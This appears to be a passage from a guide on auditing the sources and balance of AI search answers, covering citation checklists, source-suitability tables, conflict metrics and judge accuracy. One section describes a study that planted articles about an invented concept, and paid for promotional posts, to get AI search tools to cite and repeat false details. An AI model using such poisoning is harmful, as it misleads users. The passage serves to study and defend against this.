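Agnoli and colleagues scored health pages on criteria from a *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) checklist and from HONcode, a checklist designed to certify health websites. They turned six of the criteria into rules that software could apply.

| Criterion | How a page passes |
|---|---|
| JAMA authorship | It names an author or reviewer with credentials, or belongs to a trusted health organisation |
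| JAMA attribution | It has a reference list, a numbered citation link or at least two outside links |
| JAMA disclosure | It has a disclosure statement or links to a named policy |
| JAMA currency | It shows a date |
| HONcode authority | It names an author or reviewer with credentials, or comes from a government or academic institution |
| HONcode complementarity | It presents itself as supporting the patient's relationship with a doctor, not replacing it |

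The software agreed with human coders on 84% of 174 judgements about 29 pages. Unlike a site score, a checklist can separate a signed, referenced article from an anonymous one on the same site. But it looks for signs of care and doesn't test the page's claims. A page dated 2009 passes the date check even if it is out of date, and a blog that sells supplements can pass by naming a doctor, listing references and disclosing its sponsors.

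The cited pages' checklist scores were also only weakly related to whether Google's answers were right. The correlation with how well the Overviews met physicians' criteria was −0.05 for JAMA scores and 0.10 for HONcode scores. The researchers suggest that consumer health sites and blogs often disclose who wrote a page, which may have no bearing on whether the page is correct.

File format can affect the result too. The software couldn't detect references in PDFs or in pages it retrieved as plain text, so these sources always failed on attribution. They made up about 16% of the readable pages.

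### Crossing the field with the type of source

*Verified Misguidance* scores how suitable a source is from 1 to 5, using a table of ten fields and six types of source. A score of 2 or below counts as a failure. Six of the table's rows follow.

| Field | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
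| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Shopping and travel | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A blog scores 4 as a source for a recipe, which comes under everyday life, but 1 as a source for a drug dose. Forums get the top score in programming because developers test and correct one another's solutions there.

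The researchers set the scores themselves, then asked 100 other people, ten for each field, to rate the same combinations. Every score was less than two points from the raters' consensus, and the correlation between the two sets was 0.94. The table therefore seems to reflect what informed people think of each type of source in general.

This method can still go wrong when the cited page and the claim belong to different fields, because the table uses the page's field. For example, a cooking blog that mentions in passing how much of a drug is safe to take with grapefruit probably counts as everyday life and gets 4, even when an answer cites it for the dose. An auditor can avoid this by classifying the claim instead of the page.

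The types are also so broad that a blog by a professor of pharmacology gets the same score as one by an anonymous enthusiast, and a large trial gets the same score as a tiny one. A company page gets 2 in law, although an airline's own conditions are the best source for what the airline promises. An article counts as news only if it has a date and a named author, so a medical story without a byline could count as company content and drop from 3 to 2, which turns a pass into a failure.

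### The CITETRACE results

*Verified Misguidance* introduces CITETRACE, a dataset for testing both the quality of sources and whether they support the answers that cite them. It has 11,200 questions, 400 from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers chose communities where good answers need expertise and companies have a reason to influence the answers.

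The researchers put every question to ten models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, between 26 March and 9 April 2026. The prompt asked for an accurate answer but didn't specify how many sources to cite or which kinds. The 112,000 responses contained 1,271,046 citations, and they could score 761,495 of them.

| Score | What it compares | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The purpose of the page and the kind of question | 5.1% |
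| Suitability | The type of source and its field | 27.1% |
| Fidelity | The cited sentences and the text of the page | 30.6% |

Alignment is scored from its own table, in which a promotional page gets 1 for a factual question but 3 for a product comparison, and an opinion piece gets 5 when the user wants opinions. Fidelity is close to what other audits call support, except that a claim the page contradicts gets 3, which counts as a pass. An auditor would normally call that claim unsupported.

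The published percentages imply that about 53% of the citations failed on at least one score. About 6.6% failed on both fidelity and suitability, slightly fewer than the 8.3% expected if the two were unrelated. Suitability failures were more common for pages on medicine, law and finance (38.3%), where mistakes have serious consequences, than for other pages (21.1%).

Models that did well on one of the two main scores, suitability and fidelity, tended to do worse on the other. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official bodies and had a suitability failure rate of 8.0%, but 42.3% of its citations failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a fidelity failure rate of 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable, and almost a third of its citations were to blogs and social media.

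A company may not have to choose between fidelity and suitability. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on fidelity 18.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for its ordinary model, while their suitability rates differed by less than two points. Models from the same provider also resemble each other, so the evidence for a trade-off is closer to five independent cases than ten.

The provider accounted for 96% of the variance between models in suitability and alignment, and 88% in fidelity. The researchers think each provider's search system largely determines which sources its models cite. That is plausible because models that share a search system receive similar pages, but they also share a company's training methods. To separate the two causes, someone would have to give different models the same search results.

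Part of the gap in fidelity may come from how the researchers collected the citations. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker. Anthropic and Google return blocks of text with their citations, so the researchers used those. The two-sentence rule can include a sentence the citation was not meant to cover, which would make OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity look worse.

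### How far to trust the CITETRACE rates

One model, gpt-4o-mini, assigned all the labels. The researchers tested it on 200 examples per task, each labelled by three people. It matched the majority on 83.0% of source types, 83.5% of fields and 90.5% of fidelity grades. A suitability score depends on both the type and the field. If the mistakes were independent, both labels would be right about 69% of the time, but many mistakes don't change the score. For example, a medical source scores 1 whether it is labelled a forum or a blog.

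The suitability rate also depends on the scores and pass marks the researchers chose. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of the citations and get a score of 2 in five of the ten fields. Raising that score to 3 would probably cut the failure rate sharply. When the researchers moved the pass marks, the order of the models stayed similar in five of seven variants, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the 27.1% figure.

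The software couldn't retrieve the pages behind 36.8% of the citations. The share was 67.9% for forums and question-and-answer sites and 55.0% for blogs and social media, but only 19.6% for news sites. The researchers therefore call their citation failure rates lower bounds. They estimate that including the missing pages would add 7–9 percentage points to the share of citations that fail on suitability in medicine, law and finance.

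In other fields, it is less certain which way the missing pages bias the result. Forums score well in programming, shopping and everyday life, so many of the missing forum pages would have passed. About a quarter of the missing sources were PDFs and office documents, formats that governments and researchers often use. Nobody compared the missing pages with the answers, so including them could also have raised or lowered the fidelity rate.

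Even with these limits, the dataset includes cases where readers could not have judged the sources from the answer. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, for example. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of those citations failed on fidelity. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of their citations failed on fidelity.

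### Why two audits of Google disagree

Xu and colleagues found that the sites AI Overviews cite are more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, with average PC1 credibility scores of 0.732 and 0.611. But for health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages did slightly worse than ordinary results on four of the study's six criteria and about the same on authorship and complementarity. The largest gap, on HONcode authority, was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

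The studies' different choices of ordinary search results seem to explain most of this difference. Agnoli and colleagues used the top five results and left out videos, while Xu and colleagues' headline figure uses every link on the first page. Of those links, 49.9% led to social media and similar sites with little editorial control, compared with 14.2% of the links in overviews. Xu and colleagues also compared sources within each search, varying the number of ordinary results they counted.

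| Ordinary results counted | Overview sources | Ordinary results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

When the comparison uses only the first five results, the overviews' advantage becomes a very small disadvantage, close to what Agnoli and colleagues found. The first five are the better comparison for an audit of what readers see, because people seldom read much further down the page.

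Topic explains less of the difference. Agnoli and colleagues describe Xu's searches as non-medical, but the searches included a small health category with 74 overviews. In that category, the overviews' sources still scored higher than the whole first page, at 0.737 against 0.645. Xu and colleagues didn't publish a separate top-five comparison for health, so topic could still account for part of the difference.

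Scoring pages instead of sites probably isn't the main cause either, because the shift in Agnoli's data is visible at the level of sites. Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations, and the UK's National Health Service supplied 3.1% of the results but 1.5% of the citations. WebMD and Healthline, both commercial publishers, had larger shares in the overviews than in the ordinary results. However, PC1 comes from ratings of news sites and may not distinguish hospitals from commercial health sites well. Scoring the same pages with both methods would settle the question.

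The choice of site score matters too. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with three other measures. The overviews also scored higher on two of these, but those two share some underlying ratings with PC1. The third, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites, showed no significant difference.

### An invented concept that AI tools cited

Anyone can post on many of the sites that AI tools cite. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested whether posting there is enough to get false information into answers. They recorded 17,211 citations from ten tools (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese systems) to see which sites each tool cited most often. They then tried to post on 22 platforms connected with commonly cited sites. On 15 of them, a new user faced few or moderate obstacles to opening an account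 and posting.

In April 2026, the researchers published nine articles, each on a different platform, about a concept they had invented that had no earlier presence on the web. They included distinctive details that they could recognise later. Within seven days, eight of the ten tools had cited the articles, all except DeepSeek and Qwen. From the day each tool first cited them, 62.9% of the answers about the concept cited at least one of the articles, and 32.2% repeated a planted detail.

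Two other topics did worse, with only three tools citing the articles on an invented product and only three citing those on an already widely discussed matter of opinion. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that four English-language tools had cited the concept and that the other topics mostly failed. That is a fair summary of the main experiment, but a follow-up had more success. The researchers invented ten more topics, including products, places and foods, and posted three articles on each. Nine of the topics appeared in at least one tool's answers, and 32.4% of all 2,100 answers cited the articles.

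An invented term is an easy case because no other page explains it. The experiment shows that many tools will rely on a new, unconfirmed post when they find nothing else. It doesn't show that a few posts could change an answer about vaccines or tax, where good sources already exist. The weak result for the opinion topic suggests that changing such an answer would be harder, although that topic also differed in other ways.

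The platform mattered more than the number of posts. In all five matched comparisons, articles on a platform that the tools often cited appeared first. On the best of the less-cited platforms, it took 20 posts to get any result, and 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site got no citations within a week.

An answer that accurately repeats the invented definition would pass an audit of support. A page checklist might not help much, because the researchers gave every article at least three signs of authority, such as statistics, quotations or outside links. For example, an article with a date and two outside links would meet two of the four JAMA criteria. The table from *Verified Misguidance* would do better if its judge classified the articles as blogs, because blogs fail in seven of the table's ten fields.

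### Several citations with one origin

Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented scanning technique called PedoSAT. The company published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao, a Chinese AI tool, cited one of them and repeated planted details. If it had cited five of the posts, the answer would have appeared to have five sources, but all five would have come from the same client's material.

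Several citations in an answer may rely on the same original source. A site score, a page checklist and a table of source types all miss this because they grade one citation at a time. It can happen without bad intent, as when dozens of honest news sites reprint the same press release. For example, an answer might claim that a herbal tea improves sleep and cite a newspaper, a health site, a blog and the manufacturer, all of which rely on one trial of 20 people that the manufacturer paid for. The auditor should record four citations and one origin, then judge whether that trial is good enough for the claim.

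The auditor can find the origin by following each page's references. If a page has none, the auditor can look for signs of a common source, such as shared wording, identical figures and similar posting times. Liu and colleagues also recommend looking for accounts that suddenly change subject. These signs are a good reason not to count the pages as independent, though they don't prove that someone ran a campaign.

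### Grading suitability in an audit

An auditor can start from a table like the one in *Verified Misguidance*, but should choose the row that fits the claim being checked. People who know the field should set the scores before grading begins. In a company, for example, they might give the current HR policy a 5 for claims about leave, a manager's email a 3 and a forum post a 1.

The auditor should then read the pages behind the most important claims and override the table's grade where it is wrong, giving a written reason. For example, the auditor would raise the grade of an airline's own conditions for a claim about its refunds, and lower the grade of a research paper that studied 12 patients if the claim covers everyone. A second person should grade a sample without seeing the first set of grades, because these judgements are harder to reproduce than a table lookup.

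For each unsuitable source, the auditor should also look for a better one, such as an HR policy in place of a forum post. If there isn't one, the assistant should either drop the claim or make clear where it comes from.

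## Detecting answers that give one side of a conflict

In the parental leave example, the claim about 30 days' notice passes every check described so far, although the answer omits an agreement that sets 60 days. An employee who clicks the link to the payroll guide won't find any mention of that agreement.

### Why support scores miss it

Ordinary support scores pass a claim if any source backs it, even if another source contradicts it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an answer with six claims, each backed by at least one document. Other documents contradict four of the claims, but FActScore, an older measure, would still give the answer full marks.

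An answer can also lean heavily to one side without making a false statement. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) took 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and added accurate but one-sided articles to the collection a model searched. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added articles and judged that all 252 made verifiable claims that their sources supported. Claude Opus 4.8 then answered each question from the top five search results. Another model labelled each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels.

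When the added articles made up 6.4% of the debate articles on each topic, the average was +0.12 if they argued for the proposal and −0.13 if they argued against it. At 18.9%, the averages were +0.37 and −0.33. Answers that repeat accurate articles can pass a support check, so that check would do little to detect the shift.

An average near zero doesn't show that the individual answers are balanced. A system that argued for half of the proposals and against the other half, without mentioning the opposing side, would also average zero, so an auditor has to look at each answer.

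### Four reasons why sources differ

Two sources can give different answers without disagreeing. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONFLICTS, a dataset for distinguishing the reasons that sources' answers differ. It contains 458 questions, with an average of nine search results each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each case separately and then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

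| Type | Example question | What the sources contain | What a good answer does | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | "10th April 1912" and "April 1912" | Answers directly | 161 |
| Ambiguous question | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Different answers for different places | Gives each answer with its condition | 115 |
| Real disagreement | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Reports of benefits and advice against it | Describes the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
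| Outdated document | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 or 38, depending on the date | Gives the latest figure | 62 |
| Error or misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | The right date and a wrong one | Gives the right date and ignores the other | 5 |

The hardest distinction is between an ambiguous question and a real disagreement. To tell them apart, the annotators asked whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers. Someone can accept that the bus is faster in one city and the car in another, so an answer that presents this as a debate is misleading. The version check described earlier should catch most outdated documents.

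The auditor has to read the full pages to tell these types apart. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which looked like a contradiction, but the full articles were about different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars.

The counts in the table don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches, because the researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts. The researchers suggest that misinformation was rare because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. A search of a company's own documents may not do this.

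Models then answered the questions from the search results, with citations. A judge model classified whether each answer handled the conflict as recommended in the table, and its classifications matched human judgments in 89 of 100 cases. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, the search results supported 96% of the factual sentences, but its success in handling conflicts varied much more.

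| Type | Ordinary prompt | Model identifies the type first | Researchers supply the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Ambiguous question | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated document or error | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Real disagreement | 36% | 73% | 88% |

When the sources really disagreed, the failed answers gave one view or strongly favoured one. When there was no conflict or one source was just out of date, the failed answers often hedged or listed several possible answers. An audit has to check for both mistakes, because fixing one can cause the other. Asking the model to identify the type of conflict first doubled its success with real disagreements but made it slightly worse on questions with no conflict. Newer models may do better on both.

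### Every position, or the best-supported one

Cattan and colleagues want answers to summarise each side of a real disagreement neutrally. An auditor can then compare the answer with a list of positions without first deciding who is right. Neutral summaries also protect a minority position that later turns out to be correct.

The main objection to requiring both sides is that it can create false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when there is a clear consensus or the evidence favours one side. One of its examples is a commentator who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but adds that it's fine for others to keep questioning it. Giving both sides makes sense for opinions and interpretations, but not for a checkable fact such as a birthplace.

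False balance can do harm even if each sentence is accurate. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that presenting a settled question as a debate makes people less aware of the scientific consensus. The paper's hypothesis was that language models would retreat into false balance when users expressed scepticism about science, but this was not the main way the models failed. That result is somewhat reassuring about the models tested, though a system instructed to give both sides could behave differently.

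Weighting the positions avoids false balance but requires a way to choose the weights. Counting the sources on each side is unreliable because several may share one origin. The sources' credibility is a better guide. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* found that models resolved conflicts between sources much better when they had background information about the media outlets. Still, an outlet's reputation doesn't show which side has the better evidence.

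The right way to answer probably depends on the kind of disagreement. If people disagree about values, the answer should describe each serious position. If they disagree about facts, it should start with the best-supported position, explain how strong the evidence is, and include another position only if a suitable source supports it. If two company documents set different notice periods, the answer should give both periods and say whom the employee should ask.

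Sometimes an answer needs to mention an exception rather than present a second side. Liu and colleagues asked Perplexity, "Should we all get vaccinated?" It strongly recommended vaccination for everyone, although some of the documents it had retrieved described exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. The answer only needed to mention who should not be vaccinated, because a debate for and against vaccines would be false balance.

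### How ConflictScore works

ConflictScore measures how far an answer ignores conflicts among the documents it had. A model splits the answer into claims and compares every claim with every document separately. It labels each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Two scores follow from these labels:

Conflict count = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document ÷ all claims

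Conflict ratio = the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower is better for both the conflict count and the conflict ratio. In the six-claim example, four claims have documents on both sides, so the conflict count is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The conflict ratio is 0.38. The invented document counts below would give the same two scores.

| Claim | Supporting documents | Contradicting documents | Conflict | Ratio |
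|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | Yes | 0.67 |

The ratios add up to 2.27, and dividing by six gives 0.38.

Acknowledging the conflict can lower an answer's scores, because a document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it. For example, one answer included the claim that IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, is not fundamentally more secure than the older IPv4. One document supported this claim and five contradicted it, so the conflict count was 1 and the ratio was 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Given this result, the model rewrote the answer to include both the security features that most documents described and the risk that some devices become easier to reach from the internet. Documents on either side can support part of the new version.

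The conflict count isn't enough on its own because it misses claims that every document contradicts. Such a claim has no support, so by this definition it has no conflict and doesn't worsen the count. The ratio gives it the worst possible value, 1. It's simplest to check support first and look for conflicts only among the claims that pass.

### How well it detects conflicts

Liu and colleagues tested the labelling step on 2,293 claims, each with a set of documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged whether there was a conflict 93.5% of the time. It found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it reported were real. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were almost as accurate, at 92.8% and 93.1%.

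Much of this test is easier than an audit, because many of the conflicts came from passages altered to include a wrong answer, and many of the cases without a conflict used random, unrelated passages. The most realistic part pairs 434 claims about controversial questions with real web pages. There, the three models found 94–98% of the conflicts, but they also reported a conflict for 14–29% of the 79 claims that had none. An auditor who uses the method on controversial topics should therefore have a person check the conflicts it reports.

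The researchers examined 50 apparent errors, where the model's label for a document differed from the reference label, and found that the reference label was wrong in 28. In another 11, the document supported both sides. For example, an article about whether cats can read human emotions quoted experts on each side.

Each document gets only one label for a claim, so the method can't record a disagreement within a document. For example, an answer may cite a balanced review article but repeat only one of its positions. If the model labels the article as supporting the claim and no other document contradicts it, the score doesn't reflect the conflict.

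### Does it help to ask for balance?

Liu and colleagues also had three models each write 100 short reports from documents that disagreed. They compared three prompts: an ordinary one, one that asked the model to consider all perspectives, and one that added detailed rules about hedging and attributing claims. The table shows the conflict count for each.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Request for balance | Detailed rules |
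|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The prompts made very little difference, and the detailed rules made Qwen3 slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the detailed rules may not have helped partly because of how the method splits claims. Suppose a report states, "One study found that the drug works. Another found that it does not." A reader would call this balanced, but once a model splits it into two claims, each has a document on the other side, so both count as conflicts.

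CONFLICTS gives a more encouraging result than ConflictScore. Asking Gemini to identify the type of conflict raised its success with real disagreements from 36% to 73%. CONFLICTS judged whole answers, which is closer to what a reader sees, and used different instructions, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Prompts probably help more than ConflictScore suggests, as long as the model has documents from both sides.

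A prompt can't supply a side that is missing from the retrieved documents. Yang and colleagues tested an instruction to weigh both sides equally, a program that selected a balanced set of documents, and the two together. The program looked for two documents supporting the proposal, two opposing it and one neutral, going as far as the 50th search result if necessary. The following are the average stances when the added articles made up 18.9% of the debate articles.

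| Method | Added articles argue for | Added articles argue against |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Instruction only | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Balanced documents only | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Both | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Most of the effect came from changing the documents. But requiring two documents for and two against suits only questions without a settled answer. If someone asked whether smoking causes cancer, the program would still search for two documents against the claim.

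### Three weaknesses of ConflictScore

Counting partial support as support had little effect in the researchers' own test. On 100 examples, a stricter rule raised accuracy from 92% to 93% and left the share of conflicts detected unchanged. However, the claims in that test seem mostly to make a single point, and the judge is more likely to miss a conflict when a claim makes two. Suppose an answer claims that a drug is cheap and effective, and a document confirms the price but reports that the drug failed. Under the instructions, the judge should label the document as supporting the claim. Splitting the claim in two would reveal the contradiction.

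The rule also means ConflictScore can't replace a support check. A travel policy that covers only taxis would count as supporting the claim that staff can expense taxis and mileage.

The second weakness is that all documents count equally, so a conspiracy website can create a conflict with a medical guideline. Copies also count separately. If one independent trial contradicts a claim and four news sites support it by repeating the manufacturer's press release, the conflict ratio is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. Counting the press release once would raise the ratio to 0.5. An auditor can reduce both problems by removing unsuitable sources and grouping pages with the same origin before calculating the scores.

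Unreliable majorities can also mislead a model that uses the scores to correct itself. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite which of its claims had conflicting evidence and let it answer again, its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose from 84.9% to 89.0%. But the same method made one model abandon its correct answer that only importing and selling chewing gum were illegal in Singapore, because several documents described chewing it as illegal too.

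The third weakness, and the most serious for an audit, is that ConflictScore compares the answer only with the documents supplied to it. If the assistant never retrieved the agreement with the 60-day notice period, the claim about 30 days gets a perfect score.

Comparing an answer's sources with another AI system's won't reliably show whether the answer leaves out one side of a conflict. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared AI and traditional search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that the same query could produce very different sets of sources. An auditor who relied on one system's sources might miss a position that another system had found.

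The auditor therefore needs a separate list of what a complete answer should contain. Researchers who study search systems use such lists and call the items "nuggets". *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) describes several evaluations that score an answer by how many nuggets it covers. It also cites evidence that the share of nuggets in the retrieved documents correlates strongly with the share in the final answer. An auditor with access to the retrieved documents can get an early warning that an answer may be one-sided by checking whether the documents include every position on the list.

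### DeepTRACE and leading questions

Two of the DeepTRACE scores, which are based on users' complaints as described earlier, apply only to debates. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used DeepTRACE in August 2025 to test several search tools and research agents on 303 questions. The table gives the range across five research agents and GPT-5's ordinary web search.

| Score | What it measures | Range |
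|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Answers without statements on both sides | 55–95% |
| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers with the highest confidence rating | 0–20% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question | 12–88% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the answer never cites | 0–66% |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 13–98% |
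| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support the answer | 6–88% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations that support their statement | 31–79% |
| Citation thoroughness | Possible supporting citations that the answer includes | 9–88% |

The first two scores use 168 questions based on ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on public controversies. GPT-5 Deep Research had the lowest share of one-sided answers, at 55%. Perplexity's and YouChat's research agents both had 63%, Gemini's had 80%, and Microsoft's Copilot had 95%. Perplexity's ordinary search tool gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the questions and used very confident language in over 90% of its answers.

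Cautious language does not mean that an answer gives both sides. Copilot had the highest share of one-sided answers, but none of those answers got the top rating for confidence.

The high rates partly reflect the wording of the questions. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A list of reasons answers that question, but the user may have wanted to know whether the premise was true. GPT-5 Deep Research gave mainly arguments for a ban when asked why bottled water should be banned, and mainly arguments against one when asked why it should not.

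An auditor can measure this effect by asking each question three ways, once neutrally and once leaning in each direction. Answers to the neutral version give a fairer estimate of one-sidedness. Answers to the leaning versions show how easily a user's wording changes the response, and belong in a separate result.

DeepTRACE's test for one-sidedness is also easy to pass, because even a very long report needs only one opposing statement, with or without a cited source. A single dismissive sentence therefore passes just as a fair summary of the opposing case does. GPT-5 Deep Research averaged 142 statements per answer and Gemini's agent 24, so GPT-5 had many more chances to include an opposing statement. Length doesn't fully explain the differences in scores, since Perplexity's agent wrote fewer statements than Copilot and was one-sided much less often.

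### Leaving out answers that few documents support

A stricter test requires a response to include every valid answer and no false ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses this test for RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions. One question is when Michael Jordan was born. The documents give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a document with a planted error gives 1998. A correct response includes 1963 and 1956 but not 1998.

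On average, each question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents, of which 1.7 contain errors or irrelevant material. Llama 3.3 70B got the best result, 34.4%, with a method in which a separate copy of the model reads each document, the copies debate their answers, and another step combines them. The same model scored 32.6% when given all the documents at once.

These figures look especially bad because the scoring is all-or-nothing. With a single round of debate, the same model scored about 69% on F1, a measure that gives credit for each valid answer and takes some away for false ones. The models are also old. The experiments on what makes the models fail are more useful to an auditor than the overall scores.

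One experiment used questions with two valid answers and increased the number of documents supporting one of them from one to three. Accuracy fell by up to 8% when the model read all the documents together, because it tended to drop the answer with less support. Another experiment kept one document for each valid answer and added up to three supporting a false answer, and accuracy fell by 46%.

These questions are ambiguous, so they don't show how the models would handle a real disagreement. But they suggest that an auditor should include cases where one position appears in a single document and the other in many. For example, a company's rule may appear in one signed agreement while dozens of guides repeat an older or simpler version.

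### Auditing the positions

The following procedure checks an answer against positions that the auditor has found independently:

1. Write a neutral version of the question. Have someone who has not seen the answer search for the positions that suitable, current sources take on it.
2. Record each position with its source and the strength of its evidence. Decide whether the sources really disagree or whether the question is ambiguous, a document is outdated or a source is wrong.
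3. For each position in a real disagreement, check whether the answer states it, cites a source that supports it and describes it fairly.
4. Look for disagreements that the answer reports but the list doesn't contain. Add any that suitable sources confirm, and count the rest as invented.

The best places to search depend on the subject. For a medical question, the auditor can start with current guidelines and systematic reviews. For a company policy, the responsible department may know of an agreement that the search tool can't find. No list of positions is certain to be complete, so the auditor should set a search limit in advance and use it for every question. An auditor who is comparing systems should add a position found through one system's answer to the list for all of them.

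Fairness is the hardest part to judge. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists unfair techniques that can serve as a starting point. One is giving sources loaded labels, such as "the respected analyst" for one side and "the partisan blogger" for the other. Others are introducing an opinion with "experts agree" without naming any, presenting a partisan view as common sense, and giving a fringe view the same weight as a consensus. A second person should grade a sample, because a grader who holds one of the positions may notice only the unfairness to their own side.

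Suppose the assistant revises its answer about parental leave to "The payroll guide gives a notice period of 30 days, though some staff claim it is 60", and links only to the guide.

| Position | Stated | Cited | Fairly described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, from the payroll guide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 days, from the agreement | Yes | No | No |

The answer now includes the second position, but "some staff claim" makes a formal agreement sound like a rumour. A simple test for one-sidedness would pass it. Separate grades show the company that it still needs to add the citation and correct the description.

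The auditor can then count how often the system reports real conflicts and how often it invents them. For example, an answer about how many people have visited the International Space Station invents a conflict if it presents an old total and a newer one as conflicting. In a hypothetical audit of 200 questions, 60 have a documented conflict.

| | Answer reports a conflict | Answer reports no conflict | Total |
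|---|---|---|---|
| Documented conflict | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| No documented conflict | 14 | 126 | 140 |

The system missed 60% of the real conflicts and reported a false one for 10% of the other questions. It was right about whether there was a conflict in 150 of the 200 cases, or 75%. This is only slightly better than a system that never reported a conflict, which would be right in 140.

Suppose the company now adds an instruction to mention other points of view. The system reports 45 of the 60 real conflicts but also invents 35. It is still right in 150 cases, but it now misses only 25% of the real conflicts and invents one for 25% of the other questions. The audit should give both error rates so the company can decide which mistake would harm its users more.

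## Checking the judge and correcting the measured rate

The judge's mistakes affect every rate in an audit. The choice of judge and the audit's design can also change the measured rate substantially, as two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews show. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages supported 89.0% of claims, while Agnoli and colleagues found support for 47.1% of statements, or 56.7% after correcting for their judge's errors.

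| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | 16 to 18 September 2026 |
| Questions | 55,393 trending searches | 3,611 health questions |
| Overviews | 7,583 | 3,481 |
| Unit | Atomic claim | Paragraph or bullet |
| Units judged | 98,020 | 12,175 |
| Pages compared | All pages cited in the overview | Pages cited for that statement |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a large language model | HallOumi-8B, a small classifier |
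| Unsupported | 11.0% | 52.9%, or 43.3% corrected |

### Why the two rates differ

The health topic doesn't explain the gap, because 94.8% of the claims in Xu's health category had support, the highest share in any category. Question length explains little of it, because the support rate rose to just 49.9% when Agnoli and colleagues looked only at single questions of 44 words or fewer.

The choice of questions may still matter in other ways. Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation of AI Overviews by Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, in which the same classifier found 67% support. Trending searches are often for a fact that a news page states outright, whereas many health questions are about what to do in a particular case. Google may also have changed its system between April and September.

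Judging a larger unit of text could lower or raise the measured support rate. If 89% of single facts have support and the failures are independent, only 70% of sentences with three facts have full support. But a paragraph in the health audit passed if at least half of its sentences had support, so 91% of paragraphs with two such sentences would count as supported.

The classifier also read each page in overlapping stretches of 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words), and a sentence passed only if a single stretch supported it. If one page lists two of a drug's side effects and another lists a third, a sentence naming all three should fail, although each side effect would pass as a separate claim.

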